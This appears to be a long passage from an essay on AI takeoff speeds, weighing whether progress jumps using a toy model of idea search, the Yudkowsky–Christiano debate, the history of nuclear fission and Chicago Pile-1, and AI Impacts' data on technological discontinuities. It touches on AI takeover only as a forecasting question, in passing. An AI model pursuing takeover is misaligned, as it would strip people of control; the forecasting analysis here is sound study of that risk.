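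The chance of at least one jump of more than ten years, from either idea, is then 10 per cent for the searcher with a λ of 0.005, 43 per cent at 0.055, 36 per cent at 0.2 and 78 per cent at 1. As competence increases, jumps become more likely, then less likely, then more likely again. Apart from very poor searchers, the smoothest progress comes from a searcher good enough to find simple ideas within a few years but not to find the deep one soon.

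These figures depend on invented numbers, and the second rise disappears if deep ideas are very rare or worth little more than simple ones. But the figures show that a small improvement in competence and a large one can have opposite effects. A field that stops overlooking simple ideas will probably progress more smoothly, while one that suddenly becomes much better at everything may also find insights that would otherwise have taken it centuries. When AI systems do much of the searching, the effect therefore depends on how much better they are than the people they replace, and at which part of the work.

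### Many small ideas

Most progress comes from many ideas. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson argued that AI would develop gradually, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Different people invent and improve things over decades or centuries, and each new technology helps others invent the next, as mechanical gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to railways.

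If the kitchen's recipe has twenty parts, each adding a twentieth of the benefit, a part that the cooks find after ten years produces a jump of half a year. Even one found after thirty years produces a jump of only a year and a half. A ten-year jump happens only if the cooks find many parts at the same moment.

A commenter in another discussion of takeoff made a similar point about abilities. Researchers may neglect an ability for years, then improve it very quickly once they start working on it, because they find the easy improvements first. But if something as demanding as taking over the world draws on many abilities, the jumps in each may average out into fairly smooth progress overall. The commenter wasn't sure of this, and it holds only if each ability contributes something without the others. If every ability is essential, the whole effect appears only when the last one is developed.

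Yudkowsky suspects that intelligence is often like this. In his exchange with Christiano, he argues that an AI with 19 of 20 critical insights needn't have 95 per cent of the ability of an AI with all 20. They also discuss how rarely a near-complete predecessor has a proportionate share of the success. Yudkowsky asks, for example, where one could find an earlier paper with all but one of Bitcoin's ideas, and a currency based on it that handled a tenth as many transactions.

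The one-idea model can allow for this with a small change. Suppose the recipe is useless until the cooks have all twenty parts, and that they find each part separately at the rate λ. A searcher that takes five years on average to find any one part takes about eighteen years to find all twenty, because it has to wait for the slowest. Its chance of a jump of over ten years within thirty years is about 90 per cent, compared with 13 per cent when there was only one idea to find. The searcher that takes eighteen years per part, which had the highest chance before, now has a chance of only about one per cent, because it rarely finds all twenty within thirty years.

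So when ideas are useful only in combination, fairly competent searchers produce the most jumps. That helps Ngo's case in one way, since a large overhang can build up even if developers aren't especially slow at finding any single idea. But below that level of competence, worse searchers produce fewer jumps within the thirty years.

### Cruder versions usually come first

One commenter illustrated Yudkowsky's view with a steam locomotive missing an essential part. People can push it at perhaps one kilometre an hour, and as soon as somebody fits the part it accelerates to a hundred. Another replied that the first steam engines were built without key insights and still worked. They were inefficient pumps, and inventors improved them for a long time before an engine could move its own weight.

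Christiano thinks most technologies are like the pumps. He argues in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that a crude version of something is easier to build than a good one, so people normally build the crude version first. Even a deep idea then needn't cause a jump as soon as someone has it. In comments on his debate with Yudkowsky, he agreed that new methods often improve faster than old ones, but said that they usually start out worse, catch up after some work and only then pull ahead. He thought cars replaced horses this way, after a period of plenty of bad cars, though he admitted he didn't know the history well.

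Another commenter suggested algorithms as a counterexample, since a new method for sorting a list can be far faster than an old one. Christiano replied that for most such problems people quickly find a fairly good algorithm, then improve it slowly. He guessed that, for problems people care about, roughly 10 per cent of progress, measured in multiples, comes from big jumps and the other 90 from fairly smooth improvement. The commenter then mostly withdrew the objection. Ideas may arrive abruptly, but turning them into performance takes money, work and further ideas, so performance rises more smoothly.

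Suppose the cooks in the kitchen discover the recipe after ten years but need five more to get it working properly. By then there are fifteen ovens, so the gain is worth fifteen years of progress. It arrives over five years, which adds an average of three years' worth of progress per year to the usual one. The kitchen therefore improves four times as fast as before during those five years, but no single step is worth close to ten years of progress.

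This reply weakens the arguments of both Ngo and Shah, since it applies to simple ideas that come late as well as to deep ones. How much it weakens them depends partly on how competent developers are. A commenter objected that few people invest in a new method while it is still worse than the old one, which leaves more room for rapid improvement when they switch. Competent developers would notice a promising crude version early and improve it steadily, while incompetent ones might ignore it for twenty years and then put all their resources into it at once. In that case, Ngo's overhang would build up after the discovery instead of before it.

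The same commenter added that a few new technologies have far more impact than the rest, so jumps can matter a great deal even if rare. Christiano's rough figure of 10 per cent doesn't rule that out. He also accepts that some things have no useful crude version, for instance when a project has an enormous fixed cost and nobody can build a smaller one. The biggest exception he gives is nuclear weapons, the same example Shah used against Ngo.

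## What does the discovery of nuclear fission show?

Shah cited the history of nuclear weapons as a case of deep understanding. That history also includes a delay of about four years, during which some of the world's best physicists overlooked an idea already in print. This is the sort of mistake Ngo worries about. The dates are well known, so we can ask what the understanding and the delay each contributed to the jump.

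### Fission, chain reactions and critical mass

An atom's nucleus consists of protons and neutrons. The number of protons, or atomic number, determines the element. Uranium has 92 protons and barium has 56. In fission, a heavy nucleus absorbs a neutron and splits into two pieces of roughly similar size. Splitting a uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts, while a typical chemical reaction releases a few electronvolts per atom. The split also releases two or three neutrons, because heavy nuclei contain proportionally more neutrons than lighter ones.

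These neutrons can split other nuclei, which release more neutrons. Whether this chain reaction grows depends on the multiplication factor *k*, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. If *k* is 0.5, a thousand fissions lead to 500, then 250, and the reaction dies out. If *k* is 2, they lead to 2,000, then 4,000. In a small lump of uranium, most neutrons escape through the surface. A bigger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so a smaller share escapes and *k* rises. The critical mass is the amount at which *k* reaches 1.

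Uranium comes in several isotopes, which differ in their number of neutrons. The one that splits most readily, uranium-235, makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. A bare sphere of almost pure uranium-235 becomes critical at around 50 kilograms, or less if a heavy casing reflects neutrons back into it. Anyone who wants a bomb must therefore either separate uranium-235 from the rest or use a reactor to make plutonium, another element that splits readily, and both take a great deal of work.

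### Near misses, 1932–1938

James Chadwick identified the neutron in 1932. Because it has no electric charge, nuclei don't repel it, which makes it an excellent probe. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction, which could sustain itself if some element gave off more neutrons than it absorbed. According to Invention and Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, the eminent physicist Ernest Rutherford considered this impossible. Szilard looked for a suitable element but didn't find one.

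In 1934 Enrico Fermi and his group in Rome bombarded one element after another with neutrons. Many of the lighter nuclei absorbed a neutron and turned into the next element up, so Fermi hoped that uranium, the heaviest element known, would turn into element 93. Uranium became radioactive in a new way, but the decays were far more complicated than he expected. He studied one with a half-life of 13 minutes, showed that it didn't belong to any element from 86 to 92, and concluded that he had made something heavier than uranium.

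The German chemist Ida Noddack pointed out a gap in this proof almost at once. Fermi had compared the new substance only with uranium's near neighbours. *Explaining a few discoveries* (Garscadden, 2017) quotes her: "It is conceivable that the nucleus breaks up into several large fragments". These would be isotopes of much lighter elements. She sent copies of her paper to Fermi and to Otto Hahn, a leading radiochemist in Berlin, but neither followed it up. Szilard never saw it because it appeared in a journal few physicists read. So by the end of 1934 Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but no reaction to use, and nobody had connected his idea with the reaction Noddack had suggested.

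Fission was discovered late mainly because nearly all physicists accepted a theory that seemed to rule it out. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, explains that they thought a neutron couldn't knock anything heavier than an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons) out of a nucleus. No experiment had shown an exception, and George Gamow's successful 1928 theory of radioactive decay appeared to explain why. Physicists assumed that an incoming neutron hit one small cluster inside the nucleus and didn't affect the rest. On that assumption, a uranium nucleus was 10⁴⁵³ times less likely to split into equal halves than to eject an alpha particle.

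The calculation was correct, but the assumption was wrong. In 1936 Niels Bohr proposed that the neutron instead shares its energy among all the particles in the nucleus. By then other physicists had calculated the energy of nuclei fairly accurately by treating them as drops of liquid, which can wobble, stretch and pinch in two. Bohr and a colleague did consider vibrations of the whole nucleus, but they pictured it as a solid bead. Pearson thinks they might well have predicted fission if they had pictured a liquid drop.

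The theory also affected how people interpreted their experiments. In 1934 or 1935, Fermi ran a test that could have revealed fission. He placed uranium next to an ionisation chamber, a device that registers an electrical pulse when a charged particle passes through. He wanted to see whether neutrons made uranium emit fast alpha particles, so he wrapped the uranium in thin aluminium foil to block the slow ones it always emits. The foil also blocked the fission fragments. Other groups apparently saw the large pulses that fragments produce, but attributed them to faults in their electronics.

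Chemists fared little better, partly because they deferred to physicists. In 1936 Fritz Strassmann, Hahn's colleague in Berlin, reported what looked like barium in uranium that had absorbed neutrons. Lise Meitner, the group's physicist, told him to leave that sort of thing to physicists and throw his results away. In Paris in 1938, Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savić found a substance that behaved chemically like lanthanum, element 57. It was lanthanum, but they assumed it must be actinium, a chemically similar element much closer to uranium, and were stuck when further tests ruled this out.

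In December 1938 Hahn and Strassmann showed conclusively that a product they had taken for radium was barium. They announced the result reluctantly and conceded that a series of coincidences might have misled them. Twelve days before they submitted the paper, Fermi had received a Nobel Prize, partly for the elements he had supposedly discovered. The activity he had attributed to them came from technetium, element 43. Noddack's earlier claim to have discovered element 43 was one reason physicists distrusted her.

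### Was the idea really available in 1934?

Noddack was a credible scientist. She had helped to discover the element rhenium, and Nuclear Museum's *Ida Noddack* lists three Nobel nominations. But she had identified a possibility that Fermi hadn't excluded, which was not enough reason to believe it. A physicist who took Gamow's theory seriously could reasonably have thought that other unanswered questions deserved his time more.

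The case for an oversight is stronger after 1936, by which time Bohr's account of the nucleus had removed the best argument against fission and Strassmann had seen signs of barium. The energies also support it. Werner Heisenberg had established in 1933, before Fermi experimented with uranium, that heavy nuclei are less stable than medium-weight ones and contain proportionally more neutrons. Anyone who had applied this to Noddack's suggestion would have seen that splitting uranium should release a huge amount of energy and some spare neutrons. Pearson finds it remarkable that Fermi apparently didn't make this connection.

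Two members of Fermi's group, Emilio Segrè and Edoardo Amaldi, later said that somebody could have discovered fission as early as 1935. But hindsight probably exaggerates how close such near misses were. Shells and Pebbles' *The Discovery of Fission and Katharine Way* traces how one of them was exaggerated as it was retold. In 1938 Katharine Way, a doctoral student of the physicist John Wheeler, found that the liquid-drop equations had no solution for a heavy nucleus that spun fast enough. She and Wheeler took this as a sign that the model had broken down, which was reasonable because it also gave wrong answers about magnetism. Wheeler described the episode soberly in 1977, but two decades later he wrote that they might have thought of fission had they followed her lead. Way herself doesn't seem to have claimed that.

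So the delay was two to four years, depending on how much theory one thinks the discoverers needed. The experiment was possible throughout, and Pearson says an ionisation chamber test without the foil would have been no harder in 1935 than in 1939.

### From explanation to bomb, 1939–1945

After Hahn and Strassmann found barium, the rest of the science followed quickly. Meitner, who was of Jewish origin, had fled to Sweden in 1938. Hahn wrote to her, and over Christmas she discussed the result with her nephew Otto Frisch, a physicist who worked with Bohr. They combined Bohr's idea of shared energy with the picture of the nucleus as a liquid drop. They realised that in a nucleus as large as uranium's, the electric repulsion between protons nearly cancels the surface tension, so a single neutron can make the nucleus wobble until it splits. Frisch told Bohr, who exclaimed, "Oh, what idiots we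 have all been!"

Frisch saw the large pulses in an ionisation chamber within two weeks of returning to Copenhagen and submitted his results on 16 January 1939, ten days after Hahn and Strassmann's paper appeared. Several American laboratories repeated the experiment that month. Bohr and Wheeler worked out a detailed theory the same year.

It still wasn't obvious that anyone could make a bomb. A bomb made from natural uranium seemed to need tonnes of it, if it could work at all. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Birmingham, estimated in a memorandum for the British government that about a kilogram of pure uranium-235 might be enough. The estimate was far too low, but it made a bomb look like something a country could build during the war.

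On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite. Graphite slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium-235. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August, less than seven years after Hahn and Strassmann found barium in irradiated uranium.

### How large was the jump?

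Explosives are usually measured by how many kilograms of TNT have the same effect as one kilogram of the explosive. Grace reports that explosives went from about 0.5 to about 2 on this scale in roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500.

A rise from 0.5 to 2 is two doublings, so each doubling took about 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes eleven more doublings, or about 5,600 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses a more careful fit and puts the jump at around 7,000 years. Other assumptions about the earlier trend still give more than 3,000 years. If anything, the comparison understates the jump, because it includes the weight of the casing and machinery for nuclear weapons but only the explosive itself for the others.

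Cost is a different matter. AI Impacts compared the price of the same explosive energy from different sources, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, with development costs | $111,000 |
| Planned US nuclear weapons, 2013 | $400 |

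AI Impacts found no clear progress in cost-effectiveness from the first bombs, though the evidence is limited. The 1920 figures cover only the explosive material, and there is no long price record for calculating a trend. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, adds that a conventional raid of equal power needed many aircraft and crews, while an atomic bomb needed only one of each. Destruction per dollar, including delivery, may therefore have jumped even though explosive energy per dollar did not.

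Grace considered whether the figures support a general theory of smooth progress. If every possible project gets a little cheaper each year, people will start each one as soon as it becomes worthwhile, and nothing will ever be a spectacular bargain. The bomb's price seems to fit this theory, but its history doesn't, because nobody had rejected the idea in earlier years as too expensive. Most physicists hadn't thought it possible, and when governments did consider it, they almost immediately decided it deserved a sizeable share of national output. The similarity in price to TNT may be largely a coincidence.

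### Where the size of the jump came from

Very little of the jump in explosive power came from the delay. Conventional explosives had been improving by about 0.14 per cent a year, so four extra years made them perhaps half a per cent better. If Fermi had left off the foil and somebody had built the same bomb in 1941, it would have exceeded earlier explosives by practically the same factor. In terms of the earlier model, fission was an idea worth about the same whenever people found it.

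The size of the jump came mostly from physics. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, shows that nuclear sources typically store about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones. The weakest nuclear source in her table stores more than a thousand times as much as the best chemical fuel, and nothing in the table falls between them. Steady work on chemical explosives could not have closed that gap.

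A gap in nature doesn't by itself guarantee a jump in technology, since the first device could have used the new source very badly. For example, the first jet-propelled cars to beat the land speed record beat it only narrowly. Grace attributes the difference to critical mass. A nuclear weapon with too little material or containment fails to start a nuclear explosion at all, rather than producing a weak one. If she is right, a country that had spent a little on the problem every year for centuries would have had no nuclear weapons for most of that time and then suddenly very powerful ones.

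A commenter on her essay objected that weak nuclear explosions are quite possible. Plutonium from ordinary reactors tends to start its chain reaction too early and blow the device apart, with a yield below a kiloton. But if a device as heavy as the 1945 bomb had fizzled in this way and yielded the equivalent of only 500 tons of TNT, it would still have released about a hundred times as much energy as its own weight in TNT. The threshold made the jump larger, but the energy in the nucleus would have produced a large jump without it.

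The 1945 bombs were crude. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, gives the best ratio to TNT in 1960 as 5 million, over a thousand times better than the first bombs. Christiano's rule that bad versions come before good ones therefore held for nuclear weapons too, but it didn't make the change gradual, because the bad version was already thousands of times better than any other explosive.

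Wartime spending affected the date of the jump in explosive power much more than its size. The Manhattan Project cost between $20 billion and $26 billion in 2014 dollars, and Grace suggests that the United States paid heavily for speed. She also points out that slower work wouldn't have made the trend smooth. Even if explosives had improved steadily over the seven years after the discovery of fission, each year would have brought about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

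### What built up during the delay

Some resources that a late idea could use did accumulate between 1934 and 1938. Laboratories built more and larger particle accelerators, universities trained more nuclear physicists, and theorists produced the two ideas that Meitner and Frisch later combined. This helps to explain why the science moved so fast in early 1939. Meitner and Frisch took a few days to explain a puzzle that had occupied three groups for four years, and laboratories around the world already had the equipment to check their answer. Within a couple of years physicists had also found the real elements 93 and 94, neptunium and plutonium. Ngo's description fits this episode well, although the gains that followed the late idea were in knowledge.

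When fission was discovered, no stockpile of bomb materials existed. Nobody had separated a useful quantity of uranium-235, because nobody had any reason to. There were no reactors, no plutonium and no stock of graphite pure enough for a reactor. About 90 per cent of the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, went on building factories and producing the fissile material. The knowledge came before the materials and factories, as if the cooks in the earlier kitchen example had learned the recipe before the owner bought any ovens.

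The remaining candidate for the overhang is general wealth. Grace suspects that nuclear weapons "were just discovered after it was cost-effective to build them", so in a sense the overhang was an industrial economy that could afford them. It is hard to say how long this had been true. The war raised the value of any new weapon so much that a project worth 1 per cent of national output in 1943 might not have been worth it in 1936, and four more years of economic growth can't have made much difference to what the United States could afford.

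An earlier discovery might still have changed how abrupt the bomb seemed to people at the time. If fission had been discovered in 1935, governments at peace would perhaps have spent less on it, so reactors might have appeared years before bombs and given the public longer to think about what was coming. But this is conjecture, and other outcomes are at least as plausible. Pearson suggests that the war might have gone nuclear sooner, or that fear of nuclear weapons might have prevented it and left the Nazi regime in place. Wheeler thought that Germany might have built the bomb first if scientists had followed up Noddack's suggestion.

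On the whole, Shah's reading fits the history better. People had to understand the nucleus before they had any reason to want separated uranium, and a scientific community without Chadwick's, Gamow's and Bohr's discoveries would not have produced a bomb in 1945, whatever other resources it had. Such a community would have made fewer jumps in the twentieth century. This supports Shah's claim that better searchers reach ideas that others don't, though if the weaker community had eventually reached the same ideas, its jump would have been about as large.

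### The almost critical pile

Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from the same history, that a precursor can be very close in design and still give no useful warning, because the results on either side of a threshold are so different. Christiano had argued that before an incredibly powerful AI there will be one that is merely very powerful. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky replies that there was an almost critical pile before the Chicago pile succeeded, but it existed only one hour earlier.

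He gives the example of *k* at 0.999 and at 1.001. At 0.999, each neutron that enters the pile leads to a total of a thousand over the following generations before its chain dies out. At 1.001, the number of neutrons grows by 0.1 per cent each generation. It nearly trebles after a thousand generations and reaches about 22,000 times the original after ten thousand.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes how Fermi had his team withdraw a control rod, which absorbs neutrons, by another twelve inches. This raised *k* to 1.0006. The radioactivity then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, which made it about 16,000 times as strong. Fermi had predicted that it would keep climbing. He also knew not to raise *k* much further, since at around 1.0065 the reaction no longer depends on the small share of neutrons that emerge late, and grows far too fast for anyone to control.

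Nuclear fission is a good example of a threshold, because the neutrons within a single pile suddenly multiply when *k* passes 1. Grace points out that people often confuse this threshold with the jump in explosive power. That jump came from the move from chemical to nuclear energy, since older explosives also worked by chain reactions.

The pile's history also shows how slowly people approached the threshold. The team needed 330 tonnes of graphite, 4.9 tonnes of uranium metal and 41 tonnes of uranium dioxide to reach it, and industry had to make all of this unusually pure. The neutron count changed abruptly with *k*, but *k* rose only as the material arrived, so an observer who tracked the tonnes of graphite would have seen the threshold approaching for months.

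The pile had little immediate effect on the world. It ran at very low power, and the first bomb was still more than two and a half years away. The supply of material largely determined that timing, since most of those years went into building factories and making enough uranium-235 and plutonium. Physics made the bomb powerful, but the expense of the material also made the final step look more abrupt. Engineers normally build several poor prototypes and learn from them, but these engineers had so little material that they had to solve most of the practical problems first.

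Yudkowsky could fairly answer that this doesn't matter to his argument, which is about whether near misses have a proportionate effect. Here they had almost no effect, since 90 per cent of a critical mass was no use in battle. But observers who understood the process had plenty of warning from quantities other than the final result, and the Chicago team knew in advance roughly where the threshold lay.

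### An error that produced no jump

Germany seemed to have every advantage in 1939, including Hahn, Strassmann, Heisenberg and the discovery of fission. Yet German physicists never got a reactor to go critical, and If Anyone Builds It mentions that the country wasn't close to having nuclear weapons by 1945.

In one especially well-known mistake, the physicist Walther Bothe measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs in 1941 and got too high a figure, probably because his samples were impure. The Germans relied instead on heavy water, which also slows neutrons, but they could get only small amounts of it, from a plant in Norway. In the United States, Szilard had suspected that impurities such as boron were spoiling the graphite and pressed manufacturers to remove them. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's figure mattered. The German army also concluded in 1942 that a bomb wouldn't be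 ready in time to affect the war, and the programme never received anything like the American budget.

Whichever causes mattered most, the error didn't lead to a later jump in German progress, because the war ended before anyone could correct it. The least competent searchers in the earlier model also run out of time.

Bothe's mistake didn't delay the world's first reactor either, because the Americans hadn't made the same mistake. In the four years before 1939, however, capable researchers in Rome, Paris and Berlin all looked at the products of fission but began from the same rule about alpha particles. Three laboratories therefore gave hardly more protection against error than one would have. A whole field will leave an idea unused for years only if its members are wrong in the same way.

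## Do technologies that people work hardest on progress more smoothly?

Fission is a single case, and people discuss it because it was dramatic. A larger set of technologies, including dull ones, can show how often progress jumps and whether jumps are rarer where many people work on the problem. More effort should help a field find its simple ideas sooner. If more effort also makes progress smoother, that supports Ngo's view that jumps come from potential that people were slow to use.

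### Jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts assembled such a collection. It offered a bounty in 2015 for examples of abrupt progress, and its researchers examined 38 trends. Grace reports that ten events each brought more than a century of progress at once and clearly broke with an established trend. They include nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun, the *Great Eastern* and the first transatlantic cable. The oldest is the Pyramid of Djoser, which the Egyptians built to a height of 62.5 metres in about 2650 BC. The tallest structures had previously taken seven thousand years to go from 5 metres to 13. The Egyptians reached 146.5 metres within roughly a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

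Five more events brought clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too noisy or sparse for that to be very surprising.

About 32 per cent of the trends had at least one of the large, clear jumps, and 53 per cent had a jump of some kind. The averages for the large, clear ones are:

| | All trends | Trends with at least one |
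|---|---|---|
| Large jumps per year | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Share of new data points that were large jumps | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Share of total progress from large jumps | 14% | 38% |

Roughly one new data point in seventy was a large jump, but these jumps supplied about a seventh of all progress. Their share is 16 per cent if one measures progress in multiples, as Christiano did when he guessed that about 10 per cent of progress on algorithms comes from big jumps. The two figures are fairly close, though Grace's 16 per cent excludes jumps of less than a century's worth of progress.

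These trends are not a random sample. People suggested many of them because they looked abrupt, so Grace treats the 32 per cent as at best an upper limit for an ordinary technology. But she came away from the work thinking that jumps are more common than she had supposed, partly because the researchers found many where they weren't particularly looking.

Jumps also tend to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had at least one fairly sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of these a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace infers that further fast progress is much more likely after a jump, but she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

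Part of the link may come from the way AI Impacts measures jumps. Suppose a record has been growing by 1 per cent a year, starts to grow by 20 per cent a year, and the next data point comes two years later. The record has then risen 44 per cent, which would have taken nearly 37 years at the old rate. It therefore counts as a jump of about 35 years, even if the improvement came in a hundred small steps.

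### Features and purposes

The finding closest to the question is that jumps were more common in trends in product features than in other trends. Grace defines features as things that are good to have but aren't the main point of a product, and separates them from measures of how well the product does its job. The size of a ship is a feature, for example, because shipowners mainly want to carry cargo and passengers at a profit. The 16 trends in product features had 4.6 jumps each on average, while the other 22 trends had 0.7. For jumps of over a century, the averages were 2 and 0.3. These figures include the less clear jumps.

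One natural explanation is that nobody was trying very hard to maximise the features. If shipowners enlarge their ships only when it pays, the record for size will usually be well below what shipbuilders could achieve, and one determined person can break it by a wide margin. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel seems to have done this with the *Great Eastern*. As far as Grace can tell, the ship existed because Brunel thought it would be good. By many measures, it remained the largest ship ever built for forty years, but its owners never filled the holds and ran it at a loss for years.

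AI Impacts gives a theoretical reason to expect smoother progress in the things people care about directly. Suppose guns can fire bullets at 100 metres a second, and a gun that reached 500 would be a hundred times more useful than one just below that speed. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make one. When they succeed, bullet speed jumps, but the new gun is also far more expensive, so buyers don't suddenly get much more for their money.

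That argument only works if somebody knows in advance that the faster gun is possible and what it would be worth. Manufacturers won't spend heavily on an opportunity they haven't noticed, and if one of them comes across it cheaply, value for money will jump along with speed. So the argument assumes that developers are competent in the way Ngo doubts.

The difference between 4.6 and 0.7 could also have other explanations. Grace points out that product features may be easier to measure, so researchers both choose them more often and find more jumps in them. The other group also includes totals such as the number of books a country produces, which combine thousands of people's work and would probably be smooth however hard anyone tried. Only three trends measured something like overall value, including costs. The researchers found no jumps in these, but the data were so poor that they could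 easily have missed one.

Most importantly, nobody measured effort, either by the number of people who worked on each trend or by how much they spent. One of the questions Grace would like somebody to answer is whether jumps are rarer when more effort goes more directly into a trend. Her figures weakly suggest that they are.

Some of the ten largest jumps came from enormous projects, including the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile, on which a government suddenly began to spend far more than anyone had before. Steady effort may well make progress smoother, but a sharp increase in effort can produce a jump by itself.

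### Superconductors

Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. In 1911, physicists discovered the first, mercury, which superconducts only below 4.2 kelvin (about −269 °C). Over the following decades they found others that worked at gradually higher temperatures. A 1957 theory explained superconductivity, and physicists took it to mean that no material could superconduct above about 30 kelvin.

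Researchers had mostly looked for superconductors among metal alloys. In 1983 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller turned to oxides, and in 1986 they found a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 kelvin. This surprised theorists but wasn't much of a break in the trend. But the following year, researchers found a related ceramic that worked above 90 kelvin. At the average rate since 1911, about a third of a degree a year, the extra 60 degrees would have taken well over a century. By 1988 the record was around 125 kelvin.

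Here the record jumped even though people had been trying to raise it for 75 years. As with fission, a successful theory had given the field a shared reason not to expect much from what turned out to work, in this case oxides. More physicists with the same expectations would probably have tested more alloys. Competence also mattered in the way Shah would expect, since it took two unusually independent researchers to try oxides. It isn't clear how soon a more competent field would have tried them, so we can't tell from this case how much of the jump came from the delay.

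The biggest step came after Bednorz and Müller had shown where to look. Many researchers turned to similar materials, and within two years the record temperature for superconductivity had quadrupled. When many capable people learn from one discovery where to find a backlog of improvements, they can use it up very quickly, which looks like a jump on a graph.

### Crossing the Atlantic

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic produced a jump in the record for crossing speed for a different reason. The speed of aeroplanes didn't count towards the record until they had the range to cross. Nobody seems to have overlooked an opportunity, since shipping companies had raced each other across the ocean for about eighty years, and the fastest regular liner held a title called the Blue Riband. Aircraft designers were working hard too, and several teams were competing for a newspaper's cash prize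 when John Alcock and Arthur Brown won it in 1919.

More effort could have made this jump larger or smaller. If engineers had improved the range of aeroplanes faster, a slower plane would have made the first crossing earlier and beaten the liners by a smaller margin. The same work on speed would have increased the margin.

The same thing happened with missiles. A ballistic missile flies without power for most of its journey, so it can only go far if it starts out very fast. Grace calculates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, so a slow intercontinental missile could not have come first. When the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, the minimum time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. But rockets had been getting faster for years, and anyone who compared their progress with that of aeroplanes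 could have predicted the jump.

Four of the ten largest jumps were in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Steady effort doesn't prevent jumps of this kind.

### Penicillin

Penicillin is the opposite case. People left this valuable discovery unused for years, but AI Impacts found no jump in progress from it. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) attributes a ten-year delay largely to scepticism and misunderstanding about penicillin's chemistry and medical uses. Alexander Fleming, who discovered it, insisted that it was only suitable for infections on the surface of the body, but Howard Florey and Ernst Chain developed it as an injection.

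Ngo's argument might lead one to expect a sharp improvement once doctors could finally use penicillin. AI Impacts looked for one in syphilis, an important early use of the drug. American deaths from syphilis fell a lot around that time, but they fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use, and neither deaths nor cases show a jump of more than ten years' progress. Penicillin was much less unpleasant to take than the drug before it, but a tentative reading of the medical literature suggests that it wasn't much more effective, provided that patients took the older drug.

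Doctors were using that older drug before Fleming discovered penicillin, and it was so much better than earlier treatments such as mercury that people called it the "magic bullet". By the time penicillin became available, doctors had also tried infecting patients with malaria. Much of the improvement in treating syphilis had therefore already happened. In the terms of the earlier model, the existing treatments were substitutes for penicillin, so it had less to add when it came into use.

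Syphilis was only one of penicillin's uses, and the drug may have caused a jump in the treatment of some other infection. Its largest improvement over other syphilis treatments was probably that it was less unpleasant, but we have no good data on that. Still, the case shows that a long delay produces a jump only if the idea is also hard to replace.

### Poor first versions

Korzekwa thinks the first version of a new technology is almost always of very little practical use. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't make enough to save the first patient. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. On the first nonstop transatlantic flight, Alcock and Brown took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland. The first laser didn't make a spot bright enough to photograph for publication.

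This is partly because engineers can reach a milestone most easily by sacrificing everything else. To get a wartime bomber across the ocean, they need to improve its range and can give up its ability to carry bombs. Theodore Maiman apparently won the race to build a laser because his rivals were attempting more practical designs that were harder to get right.

Progress tends to speed up after a new kind of device appears. Between 1800 and 1945, the brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years. After the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled every six months for more than 15 years. Telecommunications capacity, measured as amount of data multiplied by distance, doubled every six years before fibre optics and every two years afterwards. Korzekwa suggests that a new device leaves many easy improvements to be made, and that using the device helps people learn faster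 how to make them. Computer hardware is one exception, as it has continued to improve at a remarkably steady rate through several changes in the underlying technology.

Famous advances also often follow less famous ones. The best-known process for making fertiliser from nitrogen in the air came after two others, the second of which was more than twice as good as the first. When the researchers investigated possible jumps, they often found that earlier, less famous advances accounted for most of the apparent improvement.

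If these patterns hold, a late idea will usually lead to several years of fast growth instead of one leap, and the effort people put in will determine how fast that growth is. Korzekwa hasn't tested the patterns statistically, his sample began with the same crowd-sourced list of candidates, and he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the patterns is mostly wrong.

### Crowded and neglected fields

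Christiano's case for smooth progress in AI relies on the claims that giant jumps are rare when many people are working on something that has been improving steadily, and that many people will usually be working on something if it is worth a lot of money. He offers both as descriptions of what typically happens. He also expects that as the field grows, the largest advance that can come from nowhere will shrink relative to the whole field.

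*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the idea with a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive notices, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. This can only happen if the chief executive has been strangely unconcerned about profit for years, and Christiano doesn't think AI companies will be that unconcerned.

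Yudkowsky thinks that people overlook a great deal even when the stakes are high. In 2021 he gave the example of machine translation, which could be worth a fortune if it removed the barriers between languages. He guessed that about 300 programmers in the world were working on it, and that most of them were applying existing methods to another language or looking for a small change that would beat the best published score by 1.2 per cent. He said that people can fail to notice such an opportunity for arbitrarily long.

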